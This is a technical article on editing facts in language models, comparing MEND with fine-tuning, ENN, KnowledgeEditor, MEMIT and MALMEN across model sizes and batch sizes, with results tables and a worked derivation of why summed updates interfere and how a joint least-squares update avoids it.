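In ENN, the same weights have to perform the original task and make editing easy, a trade-off that a separate editor avoids. When Sinitsin and colleagues increased $c_{loc}$ tenfold, drawdown fell further to 0.65%, but the error rate of the unedited classifier rose to 7.19%. Editing an existing model this way also requires retraining it first.

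For large language models, the harder problem is memory. With a single gradient step, $\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha\nabla l_e(\theta)$, and the chain rule gives the gradient of any loss on the edited weights as

$$\nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta) = (I - \alpha H)\,\nabla_{\hat\theta} L(\hat\theta)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $l_e$. No computer has to store $H$ itself, which would have as many entries as the square of the number of weights. But multiplying by it requires keeping the intermediate results of the inner gradient computation, for each of up to $k$ steps.

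The trained weights take up even more memory because Adam needs four numbers for each one: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, training all of GPT-J would take about 96 gigabytes, plus 24 for a copy of the original model as the reference for the KL term. MEND needs 24 gigabytes for the frozen model, which is also the reference, and about 5 for the editor with its gradients and running averages. Both methods also need memory for the results of the forward pass.

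This comparison is for the standard version of ENN. Mitchell's code includes options to leave out the second derivatives or to train only the upper layers. Both are off by default, and either would narrow the gap. Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with ENN only on models with up to 139 million weights.

### Hardware and training time

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) report on the project's web page, *MEND*, that training the editor takes less than a day on a single GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion weights. This is possible partly because the optimiser has to track only the editor, and partly because the changed matrices all lie near the end of each stack, so backpropagation can skip the earlier blocks.

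Even so, the frozen model has to fit on the GPU. The 11 billion weights of the largest T5 model take up 44 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The code has a setting that stores all but the last layers in a 16-bit format, which halves the memory those weights need.

The editor must be trained before it can make its first edit, and every model needs its own editor because the editor learns from that model's gradients. Someone with a single correction to make would therefore have to spend hours training an editor, when fine-tuning could make the edit in seconds, though less cleanly. Training an editor is worthwhile only for many corrections, and only if the editor still works on a model it has already edited.

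### Which parts matter

Mitchell and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time and retrained the editor on two small models. On distilGPT-2, which has 82 million weights and had to learn ten-token continuations, the full editor had an edit success of 0.86. Edit success fell to 0.02 without normalisation and to 0.27 without the identity start.

The effect of normalisation makes sense because the editor joins $u$ and $\delta$ into one input vector. If the entries of $\delta$ are thousands of times smaller than those of $u$, the output gradient $\delta$ contributes little to that vector, and one learning rate has to suit both halves.

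The result for the identity start is harder to interpret because, in the code, the option that replaces the zeros in $U_1$ and $U_2$ with random numbers also removes the step that adds each block's input to its output. The last operation is then a ReLU, so no entry of the new key or the new output gradient can be negative. As a result, the weights in a matrix can only all move up or all move down, depending on the sign of the step size. If the published figure comes from this option, much of the fall to 0.27 may come from that restriction, and it remains unclear how much a good starting point helps.

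Both changes did much less harm on BART, which only had to learn short answers to questions. Normalisation and the identity start may therefore be essential for some combinations of model and task but only helpful for others. Using a separate editor for every matrix, instead of sharing editors between matrices, did not measurably improve edit success on either model.

Other variants transformed only one of the two vectors. The smallest of these editors, called "only smaller", always transforms the shorter vector. In distilGPT-2, the two vectors have 768 and 3,072 entries, so this editor works with 768 numbers instead of 3,840 and has about a twelfth of the parameters. It kept most of the full editor's edit success, but its drawdown was clearly higher. This may be because an editor that can change only the key or only the output gradient has less control over what else the edit affects.

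Mitchell and colleagues take this variant as a sign that MEND could scale to models with more than 100 billion weights, but they did not test it at that size. Their evidence comes from models with around 100 million weights, and the largest model they edited with the full method has 11 billion.

The size of the model may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the editor. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and its MLP vectors have 12,288 and 49,152 entries. At rank 1,920, a full pair of editors for it would have about 944 million parameters, roughly half a percent of the model, and the "only smaller" version would have 189 million. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, far more than any single GPU could hold in 2021, and every training step needs a forward and a backward pass through it.

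It is also uncertain whether the same rank of 1,920 would be enough. For distilGPT-2 and BERT, that is half the length of the joined vector, so factoring saves nothing. It is about 9% of the length for GPT-J and would be 3% for GPT-3. If the rank had to grow in proportion to the vectors' length, the full editors for GPT-3 would need about 15 billion parameters, and transforming only the shorter vector would start to matter.

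## Results for single edits, from 82 million to 11 billion parameters

In 2021 Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on seven models ranging from 82 million to 11 billion parameters. They used the same hyperparameters for all seven. In the tests below, each edit starts from the original, unedited model.

"Fast Model Editing at Scale" compared MEND with two forms of fine-tuning and two learned editors. Plain fine-tuning trains on the correction until the model ranks the desired answer first, for at most 100 steps. The other form adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the original and edited models on unrelated inputs. This requires the training set during the edit, which someone correcting a finished model may not have. The learned editors were KnowledgeEditor and ENN, which trains the model itself to be editable. All four methods changed the same matrices as MEND, in the last two or three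 blocks of each stack.

Each score comes from a single random seed and the validation part of the dataset. Validation loss also determined when MEND's training stopped, which may slightly inflate its scores. There are no error bars, but Mitchell and colleagues report MEND's result on BART twice. Edit success is 0.98 and drawdown is 0.002 in their comparison of editors, while edit success is above 0.99 and drawdown is 0.001 in their comparison of MEND variants. If these were separate runs, a difference of one or two hundredths between methods means very little.

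Some edits to T5-small, a question-answering model, give an idea of what a success looks like. The model answered "Who is India's PM?" with Satya Pal Malik, although it already gave Narendra Modi when the question spelled out "prime minister". After the edit, it answered Modi both times. Another edit moved LeBron James from the Dallas Mavericks to the LA Lakers and left the answer to "Where in the US is Raleigh?" at "a state in the South". Mitchell and colleagues had to search for unrelated questions that the model got right, since its accuracy on Natural Questions was only about 25%, but they did not have to search for edits that worked. (Some edits did spread too far, to the vice president of Mexico for example.)

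### Small models

Each cell gives edit success first and drawdown second. Drawdown is a loss of accuracy for BERT and BART and a rise in perplexity for distilGPT-2.

| Model and test | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with KL penalty | ENN | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110M, FEVER | 0.76 / <0.001 | 0.64 / <0.001 | 0.99 / 0.003 | 0.95 / 0.004 | >0.99 / <0.001 |
| BART, 139M, zsRE | 0.96 / <0.001 | 0.89 / <0.001 | 0.99 / <0.001 | 0.98 / <0.001 | 0.98 / 0.002 |
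| distilGPT-2, 82M, Wikitext | 0.29 / 0.938 | 0.17 / 0.059 | 0.93 / 0.094 | 0.25 / 0.595 | 0.86 / 0.225 |

The methods score almost the same on the question-answering test. Even plain fine-tuning reaches 0.96 on BART, perhaps because the edit labels are answers that a BART model already ranked near the top, so an edit needs to change little.

Fine-tuning's score of 0.76 on FEVER overstates how well it changes BERT's verdicts, because in about half of the edits the target is the verdict that BERT already gives. If all of these counted as successes, fine-tuning made only about 52% of the real changes, and 28% with the KL penalty. On the same assumption, MEND's score of more than 0.99 means that it made roughly 98% or more of them.

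Wikitext is the hard test because the model has to learn ten tokens instead of a short answer or a verdict. Fine-tuning scored 0.29 and raised perplexity by almost 1. Mitchell and colleagues attribute its low scores on small models to overfitting to the edit example, but overfitting alone can't explain 0.29. A method that always learned the exact wording and never generalized to rephrasings would score 0.5 if both counted equally. Either fine-tuning often failed to learn the ten-token target within 100 steps, or rephrasings count for more than the exact wording in the published score.

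ENN beat MEND on Wikitext, the hardest of the three tests, with an edit success of 0.93 against 0.86 and less than half the drawdown. It also did slightly better on BART. So when memory and retraining are not obstacles, ENN works about as well as, or better than, a separate editor network.

### Models with billions of weights

Mitchell and colleagues' larger models were GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two open GPT-style models, and the two largest T5 models, which were fine-tuned on Natural Questions. ENN needed too much memory to run on them. Each cell again shows edit success followed by drawdown, which is measured in perplexity for the GPT models and in accuracy for T5.

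| Model and test | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with KL penalty | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7B, Wikitext | 0.55 / 0.195 | 0.40 / 0.026 | 0.00 / 0.137 | 0.81 / 0.057 |
| GPT-J, 6B, Wikitext | 0.80 / 0.125 | 0.36 / 0.109 | 0.01 / 0.068 | 0.88 / 0.031 |
| T5-XL, 2.8B, zsRE | 0.58 / <0.001 | 0.55 / <0.001 | 0.03 / <0.001 | 0.88 / 0.001 |
| T5-XXL, 11B, zsRE | 0.87 / <0.001 | 0.85 / <0.001 | 0.04 / <0.001 | 0.89 / <0.001 |

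MEND has the highest edit success on all four models. Its advantage is clearest on GPT-Neo, where it scores 0.81 against 0.55 for plain fine-tuning, with less than a third of the drawdown (here, the increase in perplexity). On GPT-J the two methods are closer in edit success, but MEND's drawdown is only a quarter as large. KnowledgeEditor has an edit success of zero on GPT-Neo and more than twice MEND's drawdown.

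MEND has higher edit success than existing editors on all four models, as Mitchell and colleagues claim. They also claim consistently lower drawdown, but fine-tuning with the KL penalty has lower drawdown on GPT-Neo (0.026 against MEND's 0.057), though only half the edit success. The penalty is clearly a poor tradeoff on GPT-J, where it cuts fine-tuning's edit success from 0.80 to 0.36 and its drawdown by only about an eighth.

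Drawdown on T5 is close to zero for every method, including plain fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these models had not fully converged on question answering, since T5 first learned to fill in masked text and was fine-tuned to answer questions later. An edit is a question with an answer, so it may provide a little extra training on the task that offsets any damage it does. This explanation is plausible but still a guess. Accuracy is also a lenient measure here, as it was for BART. Either way, the T5 results give almost no evidence about which method has better locality.

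### The claim about models above 10 billion weights

In their abstract, Mitchell and colleagues call MEND the only approach that effectively edits models with more than 10 billion parameters. They tested one model of that size, T5-XXL, on which MEND scored 0.89 and plain fine-tuning scored 0.87, both with a drawdown below 0.001. That gap could easily be noise because they used a single seed, and it is hard to see why MEND would count as effective here and fine-tuning would not.

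Fine-tuning did much better on the larger model of each pair, while MEND hardly changed. MEND's lead in edit success shrank from 0.26 on GPT-Neo to 0.08 on GPT-J, and from 0.30 on T5-XL to 0.02 on T5-XXL. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but if anything they are evidence against the claim that fine-tuning fails as models grow.

The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to learned editors. KnowledgeEditor failed on T5-XXL, and ENN did not fit in memory, although Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that they ran their own version of ENN and that known techniques could reduce its memory use. MEND is also faster at editing time, since it needs one forward and one backward pass where fine-tuning may need up to 100 of each. Once the editor has been trained, this saving matters for a model with 11 billion parameters.

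When Mitchell and colleagues presented the work in 2022, they concluded more modestly that MEND "enables fast, effective editing" on models of this size, without the word "only". For large models, they chose the chart for T5-XL, where fine-tuning does badly.

Other methods were soon used to edit models with more than 10 billion parameters. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2023) introduced MEMIT, which calculates its weight changes directly, without a trained editor network, and stored thousands of facts in the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues later fine-tuned a single MLP matrix on 1,000 zsRE facts in Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Reliability stayed above 98% at every size, while generality fell from 83% on the smallest model to between 65% and 69% on the largest.

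The 2021 experiments show that MEND is dependable across model sizes. With the same design and settings, its edit success was at least 0.81 on all seven models, the largest of which, T5-XXL, has about 134 times as many weights as the smallest, distilGPT-2. Plain fine-tuning dropped to 0.29 on one of them and KnowledgeEditor to zero. These results are for one edit at a time, and MEND's edit success fell considerably when Mitchell and colleagues applied many edits at once.

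### MLP or attention matrices

Mitchell and colleagues also trained MEND to edit attention matrices instead of MLP matrices. The edit success of 0.81 to 0.89 in the table above is for MLP edits, which they found consistently more effective on large models. The difference fits the view of the MLP as a memory that looks up outputs by key, but it doesn't prove that facts are stored only there.

Later results for fine-tuning make that stronger reading doubtful. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 zsRE facts, separately at each of 160 locations. These were the whole layer, the attention part, the MLP and each of two MLP matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. They repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning at almost any location, including the attention parts, taught the models the new answers nearly perfectly. The second MLP matrix was merely the most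 stable choice, whereas training the full attention part, the full MLP or the whole layer occasionally failed at particular depths.

The choice of which weights to change mattered more for generality and side effects, and choices that improved generality tended to do more harm elsewhere. Changing a whole layer or a full MLP generalised better to rephrasings. Changing a single MLP matrix did less damage to general abilities, which Yang and colleagues tested with school-level maths problems, the MMLU exam and translation. Generality was highest for edits to early layers, roughly the third to the eighth, with a second, smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Edits to later layers best preserved general abilities.

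The 2021 comparison may have been unfair to fine-tuning, which had to change the same matrices as MEND. These are in the last blocks, where Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalises poorly. MEND can make up for a poor location because its training rewards edits that carry over to rephrasings. The evidence suggests that a better choice of layer would have raised some of the fine-tuning scores, but it is indirect, since it comes from newer models and from 1,000 facts learned together.

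### Fine-tuning with better data

The 2021 baselines also had less data to learn from than MEND. Plain fine-tuning uses only one question and its answer, while MEND's editor also trains on rephrasings and unrelated inputs. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty uses unrelated inputs but no rephrasings.

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on paraphrases of each edit and on other facts that should stay the same, some random and some similar to the edited one. They also computed the loss only on the answer, given the question, instead of on the whole text. With these changes, standard fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editors on a combined score on zsRE and CounterFact, a newer dataset of deliberately false facts. Some of MEND's advantage over fine-tuning may therefore come from its training data, which any method could use, rather than from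 the way it transforms the gradient.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared MEND with FT-M, a common form of fine-tuning, on two models with about 7 billion weights. They made each edit separately on the original model and scored it in two ways. The usual scoring feeds the model the correct answer token by token, checks each prediction, and stops where the correct answer ends. The stricter scoring lets the model write its own answer until it stops, then has another language model judge the result. The table gives reliability and then generality for 10,000 zsRE edits.

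| Model | Method | Usual scoring | Stricter scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | FT-M | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.56 / 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | MEND | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.29 / 0.24 |
| Mistral-7b | FT-M | 1.00 / 0.82 | 0.44 / 0.36 |
| Mistral-7b | MEND | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.72 / 0.66 |

Under the usual scoring, MEND's results on these newer models look as good as those of 2021, and on Mistral it generalises clearly better than fine-tuning. Under the stricter scoring, both methods score much lower, and which one does better depends on the model. MEND's lead on Mistral also does not carry over to other data. On CounterFact, FT-M had higher reliability than MEND on both models (0.87 against 0.48 on Llama, and 0.73 against 0.43 on Mistral). On real questions that the models had answered wrongly, FT-M did much better than MEND on Llama and about the same on Mistral.

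## Many edits at once: how edit success falls when updates are summed

Anyone who maintains a language model will have more than one correction to make. MEND handles a batch of corrections by computing a weight change for each one separately, always from the same unedited model, and adding the changes together. For one matrix and $k$ edits,

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta W_i, \qquad \Delta W_i = -\alpha\sum_{t}\tilde\delta_{i,t}\,\tilde u_{i,t}^\top$$

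where $t$ runs over the tokens of edit $i$. MEND already adds up the tokens of a single edit in this way, so as far as the arithmetic goes, a batch of 25 short questions is one very long edit.

### The original test

Mitchell and colleagues tried making many edits at once to BART in 2021, with batches of up to 125 zsRE questions. They trained a separate editor for each batch size and tested it on batches of that size. They did the same for ENN, which had been MEND's closest rival on small models.

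| Edits in the batch | MEND edit success | MEND drawdown | ENN edit success | ENN drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.99 | <0.001 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.007 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 0.011 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.012 | 0.11 | 0.006 |

Mitchell and colleagues write that MEND's edit success for 25 edits is 96%, with less than 1% loss of accuracy, but their table lists 0.89 and 0.011. Another version of the table lists 0.96 and 0.008 in that row, so the sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft. The 0.89 and 0.011 figures are more reliable, and Tan and colleagues also took 0.89 as the original result when they repeated the experiment.

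Multiplying edit success by batch size gives a rough count of the edits that work. For MEND this is about 22 out of 25, 59 out of 75 and 84 out of 125. Larger batches therefore still put more facts into the model, although a growing share of the edits fail. For ENN the count rises only from about 9 to 12 to 14 over the same batch sizes.

In this test, increasing the batch from 25 to 125 edits mainly causes more of MEND's edits to fail. Drawdown, the damage to the model's other answers, stays almost flat.

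ENN may have collapsed more than it had to, because Mitchell and colleagues used a single gradient step per edit to save computation, while Sinitsin and colleagues' original method allowed several. They also left fine-tuning out of the batched comparison, so we can't tell from the table whether MEND keeps its advantage over fine-tuning when edits are batched.

### Why the sum goes wrong

Take one matrix and suppose for simplicity that each edit has one token. Edit $i$ on its own changes the layer's output for its key $u_i$ by $d_i = \Delta W_i u_i$, which is the change the editor intended. The summed update does something else to the same key:

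$$\Delta W u_i = d_i + \sum_{j \neq i}\Delta W_j u_i = d_i - \alpha\sum_{j\neq i}(\tilde u_j \cdot u_i)\,\tilde\delta_j$$

Summing the updates keeps the intended change for edit $i$, but every other edit $j$ in the batch adds a cross term. The size of this term depends on $\tilde u_j \cdot u_i$, the dot product of edit $j$'s new key and edit $i$'s key, and it is zero only when the two are orthogonal.

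Two edits are enough to see the effect. Let a layer have two inputs and one output. Edit A has the key $(1, 0)$ and should raise the output by 1. Edit B has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and should lower it by 1. Both keys have length 1, so the separate updates are simply

$$\Delta W_A = (1,\; 0), \qquad \Delta W_B = (-0.6,\; -0.8)$$

Alone, each update produces exactly the intended change for its own key. $\Delta W_A$ changes A's output by $+1$, and $\Delta W_B$ changes B's output by $-0.36 - 0.64 = -1$. Their sum, $(0.4, -0.8)$, changes A's output by only $+0.4$ and B's by $0.24 - 0.64 = -0.4$. Each edit now produces 40% of its intended change, because the keys have an overlap of 0.6 and each update cancels part of the other.

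Tan and colleagues call this a cancellation effect, although cross terms can also reinforce the edits. If both edits should raise the output by 1, the sum becomes $(1.6, 0.8)$ and both outputs rise by 1.6. This overshoot may not harm the edits themselves, since an edit succeeds as long as the desired answer ranks first, but it makes the weight change larger than necessary.

With more edits there are more cross terms. Suppose each is a tenth as large as the intended change and they push in random directions. Their combined size grows with the square root of their number, reaching about 0.2 times the intended change in a batch of 5, 0.5 times in a batch of 25 and 1.1 times in a batch of 125. If they all push the same way, the total at 125 edits is more than 12 times the intended change. This is only an illustration, but overlaps that are harmless between two edits can outweigh the intended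 change in a large batch. Real edits have several tokens each, which adds further terms.

Training on large batches can only partly prevent this. The editor can learn transformations that help on average, such as removing from the new keys whatever most questions have in common. But it transforms each token's vectors separately, so it can't adjust one edit to avoid interfering with another.

For an unrelated input, every term in the sum is a cross term, so larger batches should also cause more drawdown. The editor can limit drawdown by making all its updates smaller, but this also weakens the intended changes.

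Repeating the edit on the partly corrected model would help, because the second round would work from the errors that remain after the first. In the example, both edits fall short by 0.6 after the first round. A second round brings the changes to $\pm 0.64$ and a third to about $\pm 0.78$. Ordinary fine-tuning on a whole batch works similarly, but MEND makes only one pass, using gradients of the unedited model.

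Some evidence suggests that a second pass helps in practice, though the reason may be different. In *EMSEdit*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) applied several rounds of backpropagation to batches of 8,192 edits, using a later editor that no longer sums updates. Success on the edits and their rephrasings generally rose at first and then fell with further rounds, while locality steadily worsened. Two rounds gave the best overall results. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to better use of scarce training data and don't discuss interference.

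### Do real keys overlap?

The argument has force only if keys inside real models overlap enough to matter. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived a similar interference term for editors that calculate their weight changes by formula, such as ROME and MEMIT, and then measured the overlaps. For two keys $k_i$ and $k_j$, their coefficient is

$$p(k_i, k_j) = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_i}$$

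where $C$ sums up how the entries of the model's keys vary together. A value of 0 means that an edit to fact $i$ leaves the layer's output for fact $j$ alone, and a value near 1 means that it changes both almost equally.

Hu and colleagues found non-zero overlaps in every layer of every model they examined, from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most values were close to zero, but the distribution had heavy tails, so a small number of pairs overlapped strongly. They attribute the overlaps to models having to store more facts than their vectors have dimensions. Keys were closer to orthogonal in larger models, which would fit with Tan and colleagues' finding that all the editing methods they tested did better on larger models.

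The results apply only loosely to MEND. Hu and colleagues studied edits made one after another, and the formula-based editors use the factor $C^{-1}$, which gives less weight to directions that many keys share. MEND's sum has no such correction, although its training may produce a similar effect, so the overlaps that affect a MEND batch could be larger or smaller than in that study.

Tan and colleagues measured the interference in the summed update on GPT-2. For each token, they took the difference between the output change that the combined update produced and the change that the token's own update would have produced, then divided it by the size of the second change. This residual is 0.6 for both edits in the two-key example. On GPT-2, the average residual grew with the number of edits. It was about a thousand times smaller with their own method, MALMEN, which solves for one joint update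 instead of summing.

They also checked whether this affects the answers by training two versions of their editor that differed only in how they combined the updates. With 512 zsRE edits on GPT-2, the summing version succeeded on 52.2% of the edited questions and 50.7% of rephrasings, while the joint version succeeded on 99.7% and 96.1%. Accuracy on unrelated questions was about the same. On BERT, with 512 reversed verdicts from FEVER, the summing version did worse on every measure, scoring 79.1% on the edited claims and 72.9% on unrelated ones, compared with 93.0% and 89.5% for the joint version. This comparison is the most direct evidence that summing the updates itself reduces performance.

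### How much of the decline was a choice

Interference does not fully explain the fall from 0.98 to 0.67. In 2023, Tan and colleagues wrote their own version of MEND and repeated the batched test on the same BART model. Each cell gives edit success, then drawdown.

| Edits in the batch | Original MEND, 2021 | Tan and colleagues' version, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 / 0.005 | 0.99 / 0.007 |
| 25 | 0.89 / 0.011 | 0.98 / 0.015 |
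| 75 | 0.78 / 0.011 | 0.89 / 0.026 |
| 125 | 0.67 / 0.012 | 0.91 / 0.040 |

With 125 edits, the share that fail drops from 33% to 9%, while drawdown more than triples. Tan and colleagues attribute both changes to lowering the locality weight in the training loss from 10 to 1. Training with the heavier weight favors smaller updates, and in a large batch many of these are too weak to overcome the cross terms.

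The explanation is plausible and fits the pattern in the table, but Tan and colleagues report no run that changes only this weight. They also trained the editor at ten times the learning rate and with different code. Single runs can also differ by a few hundredths, as the edit success of 0.89 at 75 edits and 0.91 at 125 shows.

At 25 edits, the new setting seems worthwhile because it raises edit success by 0.09 and drawdown by only 0.004. At 125 edits, the tradeoff is less clear. If BART started at about the 22% accuracy that De Cao and colleagues measured, and drawdown measures the drop in percentage points, a drawdown of 0.040 means the model lost nearly a fifth of its correct answers.

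Only part of MEND's well-known decline comes from a trade-off its designers chose, using a weight that suited single edits. Even in the 2023 version, going from 5 edits to 125 lowers edit success and makes drawdown almost six times as large, and no choice of weight is likely to prevent both.

### Ten thousand edits with a single-edit editor

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which inserted up to 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once, probably did the most to give MEND a reputation for failing at scale. Each cell for zsRE gives accuracy on the edited questions, on rephrasings and on unrelated questions. The unedited model already gets some of the edited questions right because the edits are true facts. For CounterFact, where the new facts are false, the first two numbers are the share of prompts for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The third is the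 share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer remains more probable.

| Method | zsRE (%) | CounterFact (%) | Time for 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 26.4 / 25.8 / 27.0 | 15.2 / 17.7 / 83.5 | – |
| MEND | 19.4 / 18.6 / 22.4 | 15.7 / 18.5 / 83.0 | 98 seconds |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 / 64.8 / 24.1 | 99.4 / 77.0 / 46.9 | 29 minutes |
| MEMIT | 96.7 / 89.7 / 26.6 | 98.9 / 88.6 / 73.7 | 7.4 hours |

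MEND was by far the fastest method, at about a hundredth of a second per edit (not counting the time to train the editor), but its edits didn't work. On zsRE, the model got fewer of the 10,000 facts right after editing than before. On CounterFact, the scores were almost the same as the unedited model's. MEND had worked well on CounterFact with a single edit, but its scores were already dropping fast at 6 edits, and it had lost all effect before 1,000. Fine-tuning did much better on the edited facts, though on CounterFact it left GPT-J unable to write fluent text.

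Summing 10,000 updates leaves the model nearly unchanged, which is odd because interference between them should scramble the outputs, as it seems to have begun to do on zsRE. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* also calls the result curious and offers no explanation. The code may have averaged the loss over the batch, which would shrink each edit's gradient as the batch grew, but the published description says only that the gradients accumulate before they enter the editor.

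The test was also hard for MEND because the editor came from the same team's earlier work and, as Tan and colleagues point out, had been trained only on single edits. Such an editor learns to make each update just strong enough to change one answer while keeping its side effects small. Training on single edits produces no cross terms, so the editor isn't penalized for new keys that overlap with those of other edits. In the earlier illustration, with overlaps of a tenth and random directions, the cross terms in a batch of 10,000 would be about ten times as large as the intended change. Fine-tuning, by contrast, had its main setting tuned for exactly 10,000 edits.

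The figures therefore show how an editor trained only for single corrections performs when it is later applied to a large batch. They provide little evidence about how many edits MEND could handle with suitable training.

### Up to 75 edits on T5

MEND's developers reached a similar conclusion at a much smaller scale. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which keeps edits in a memory outside the model, and compared it with MEND on T5-large, a question-answering model with 770 million weights. With batches of 10 zsRE edits in both training and testing, MEND had an edit success of 0.823 and a drawdown of 0.187, while SERAC had 0.986 and 0.009. A simple cache, which stores the edited answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough, also beat MEND, with 0.944 and 0.051.

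That drawdown is over ten times as high as any MEND showed on BART in 2021, but drawdown was defined differently then. In 2021 it meant a loss of accuracy, while in the SERAC experiments it is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers differently after editing, whether the new answer is right or wrong. By this stricter measure, ten edits changed nearly one in five unrelated answers.

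Mitchell and colleagues trained editors on either 1 or 10 edits at a time and tested each on batches of 1, 5, 25 and 75. At 75 edits, both MEND and ENN had higher drawdown than edit success. Training on batches of 10 did not reliably help on batches of 75.

This seems to contradict the BART results, where MEND still reached 0.78 with 75 edits. The stricter drawdown and the different model account for some of the gap. The rest may well come from the mismatch between training and use, since the BART editor had trained on 75 edits at a time and the T5 editors on 10 at most. If so, an editor can't tolerate interference from batches much larger than those it trained on, and a user has to know in advance roughly how many corrections will arrive together. Splitting a large set into small batches and applying them in turn doesn't solve the problem either, as *The Mirage of Model Editing* found MEND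 unusable for this on Llama-3-8B at every batch size tested.

### Large batches with suitable training

Training MEND on thousands of edits at a time is limited by GPU memory. Sending the training loss back through the editor usually requires storing the editor's intermediate results for every token in the batch, and these soon exceed what a GPU can hold. Tan and colleagues split the computation into pieces, which let them train MEND for large batches, with settings tuned for the purpose. They tested up to 16,384 edits on GPT-J and T5-XL.

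The comparison with MALMEN is the fairest large-scale test of MEND so far, and summing still limited how many facts MEND could edit. On BERT and GPT-2, MALMEN could edit more than ten times as many facts as MEND with similar results. On GPT-J it could edit more than a hundred times as many, although the two have the same editor architecture. In 2025, Li and colleagues used MALMEN as a baseline for their batches of 8,192 edits.

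## Solving for one joint update instead of adding many

Tan and colleagues designed MALMEN (Massive Language Model Editing Network, ICLR 2024) to prevent the interference that builds up when MEND adds many updates together. MALMEN keeps MEND's editor network but uses each token's update only to set a target, which is the change the update would make to the layer's output for that token's key. It then calculates a single weight change that comes as close as possible to all the targets together.

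### The least-squares problem

Consider one linear layer and a batch of edits with $n$ tokens in total. For token $j$, the editor turns the key $u_j$ and the output gradient $\delta_j$ into a new pair, $\tilde u_j$ and $\tilde\delta_j$. MEND would add $-\alpha\tilde\delta_j\tilde u_j^\top$ to the weights. Applied alone, this update would change the layer's output for $u_j$ by

$$d_j = -\alpha\,(\tilde u_j \cdot u_j)\,\tilde\delta_j$$

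MALMEN places the $n$ keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$, and the $n$ target changes as the columns of a matrix $D$. It then looks for the weight change $S$ that minimises

$$\|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda\|S\|^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The first term measures how far the actual output changes, $SU$, miss their targets. The other term penalises large weight changes, and the positive number $\lambda$ determines how heavily. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $S$ is zero, so $(SU - D)U^\top + \lambda S = 0$. Solving for $S$ gives

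$$S = DU^\top(UU^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

with $I$ the identity matrix. The edited weights are $W + S$.

The product $DU^\top$ equals $\sum_j d_j u_j^\top$, a sum of rank-1 updates. Multiplying it by the inverse corrects for overlaps between keys.

In the earlier two-key example, where edit A should raise the output by 1 and edit B should lower it by 1, the matrices are

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = (1,\; -1), \qquad DU^\top = (0.4,\; -0.8)$$

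Here $DU^\top$ is exactly the plain sum from before. With $\lambda = 0$, the joint solution is $(1, -2)$. It changes A's output by 1 and B's by $0.6 - 1.6 = -1$, so it hits both targets. With $\lambda = 0.1$,

$$S = (0.4,\; -0.8)\begin{pmatrix} 1.46 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.74 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = (0.8,\; -1.6)$$

which reaches 80% of each target.

MALMEN gives the editor less control than MEND does over which inputs an edit affects. In MEND, the new key $\tilde u_j$ determines those inputs, but in MALMEN it only scales the target, through the number $\tilde u_j \cdot u_j$. The joint update can also be written as $D(U^\top U + \lambda I)^{-1}U^\top$, so its reach depends on the original keys. An input whose key is orthogonal to every key in the batch gets no change at that layer, whatever the editor has learned. An edit can therefore carry over to a rephrasing only if the two wordings already produce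 overlapping keys.

### What exact edits cost elsewhere

| Weight change | Output change for A | Output change for B | Length of the update | Output change for an unrelated key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (0.4, −0.8) | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.89 | −0.8 |
| Joint, λ = 0.1, (0.8, −1.6) | +0.8 | −0.8 | 1.79 | −1.6 |
| Joint, λ = 0, (1, −2) | +1 | −1 | 2.24 | −2 |

The exact solution is 2.5 times as long as the plain sum. A's and B's keys point in similar directions but must produce opposite outputs, so the update has to amplify the small difference between them. The exact solution gets longer as the keys overlap more. Its length would be 4.5 if the overlap were 0.9 instead of 0.6, and 14 if it were 0.99.

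The last column shows the risk to locality. The exact solution changes the output for an unrelated input with the key $(0, 1)$ by −2, twice the size of the change each edit was meant to make to its own output.

Edits that agree don't have this problem. If A and B should both raise the output by 1, the exact solution is $(1, 0.5)$, which is shorter than the plain sum of $(1.6, 0.8)$ because it removes the overshoot. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the conflicting edits reach 80% of their targets and the agreeing ones 94%, because the penalty reduces the edits more when matching their targets exactly would require a larger update.

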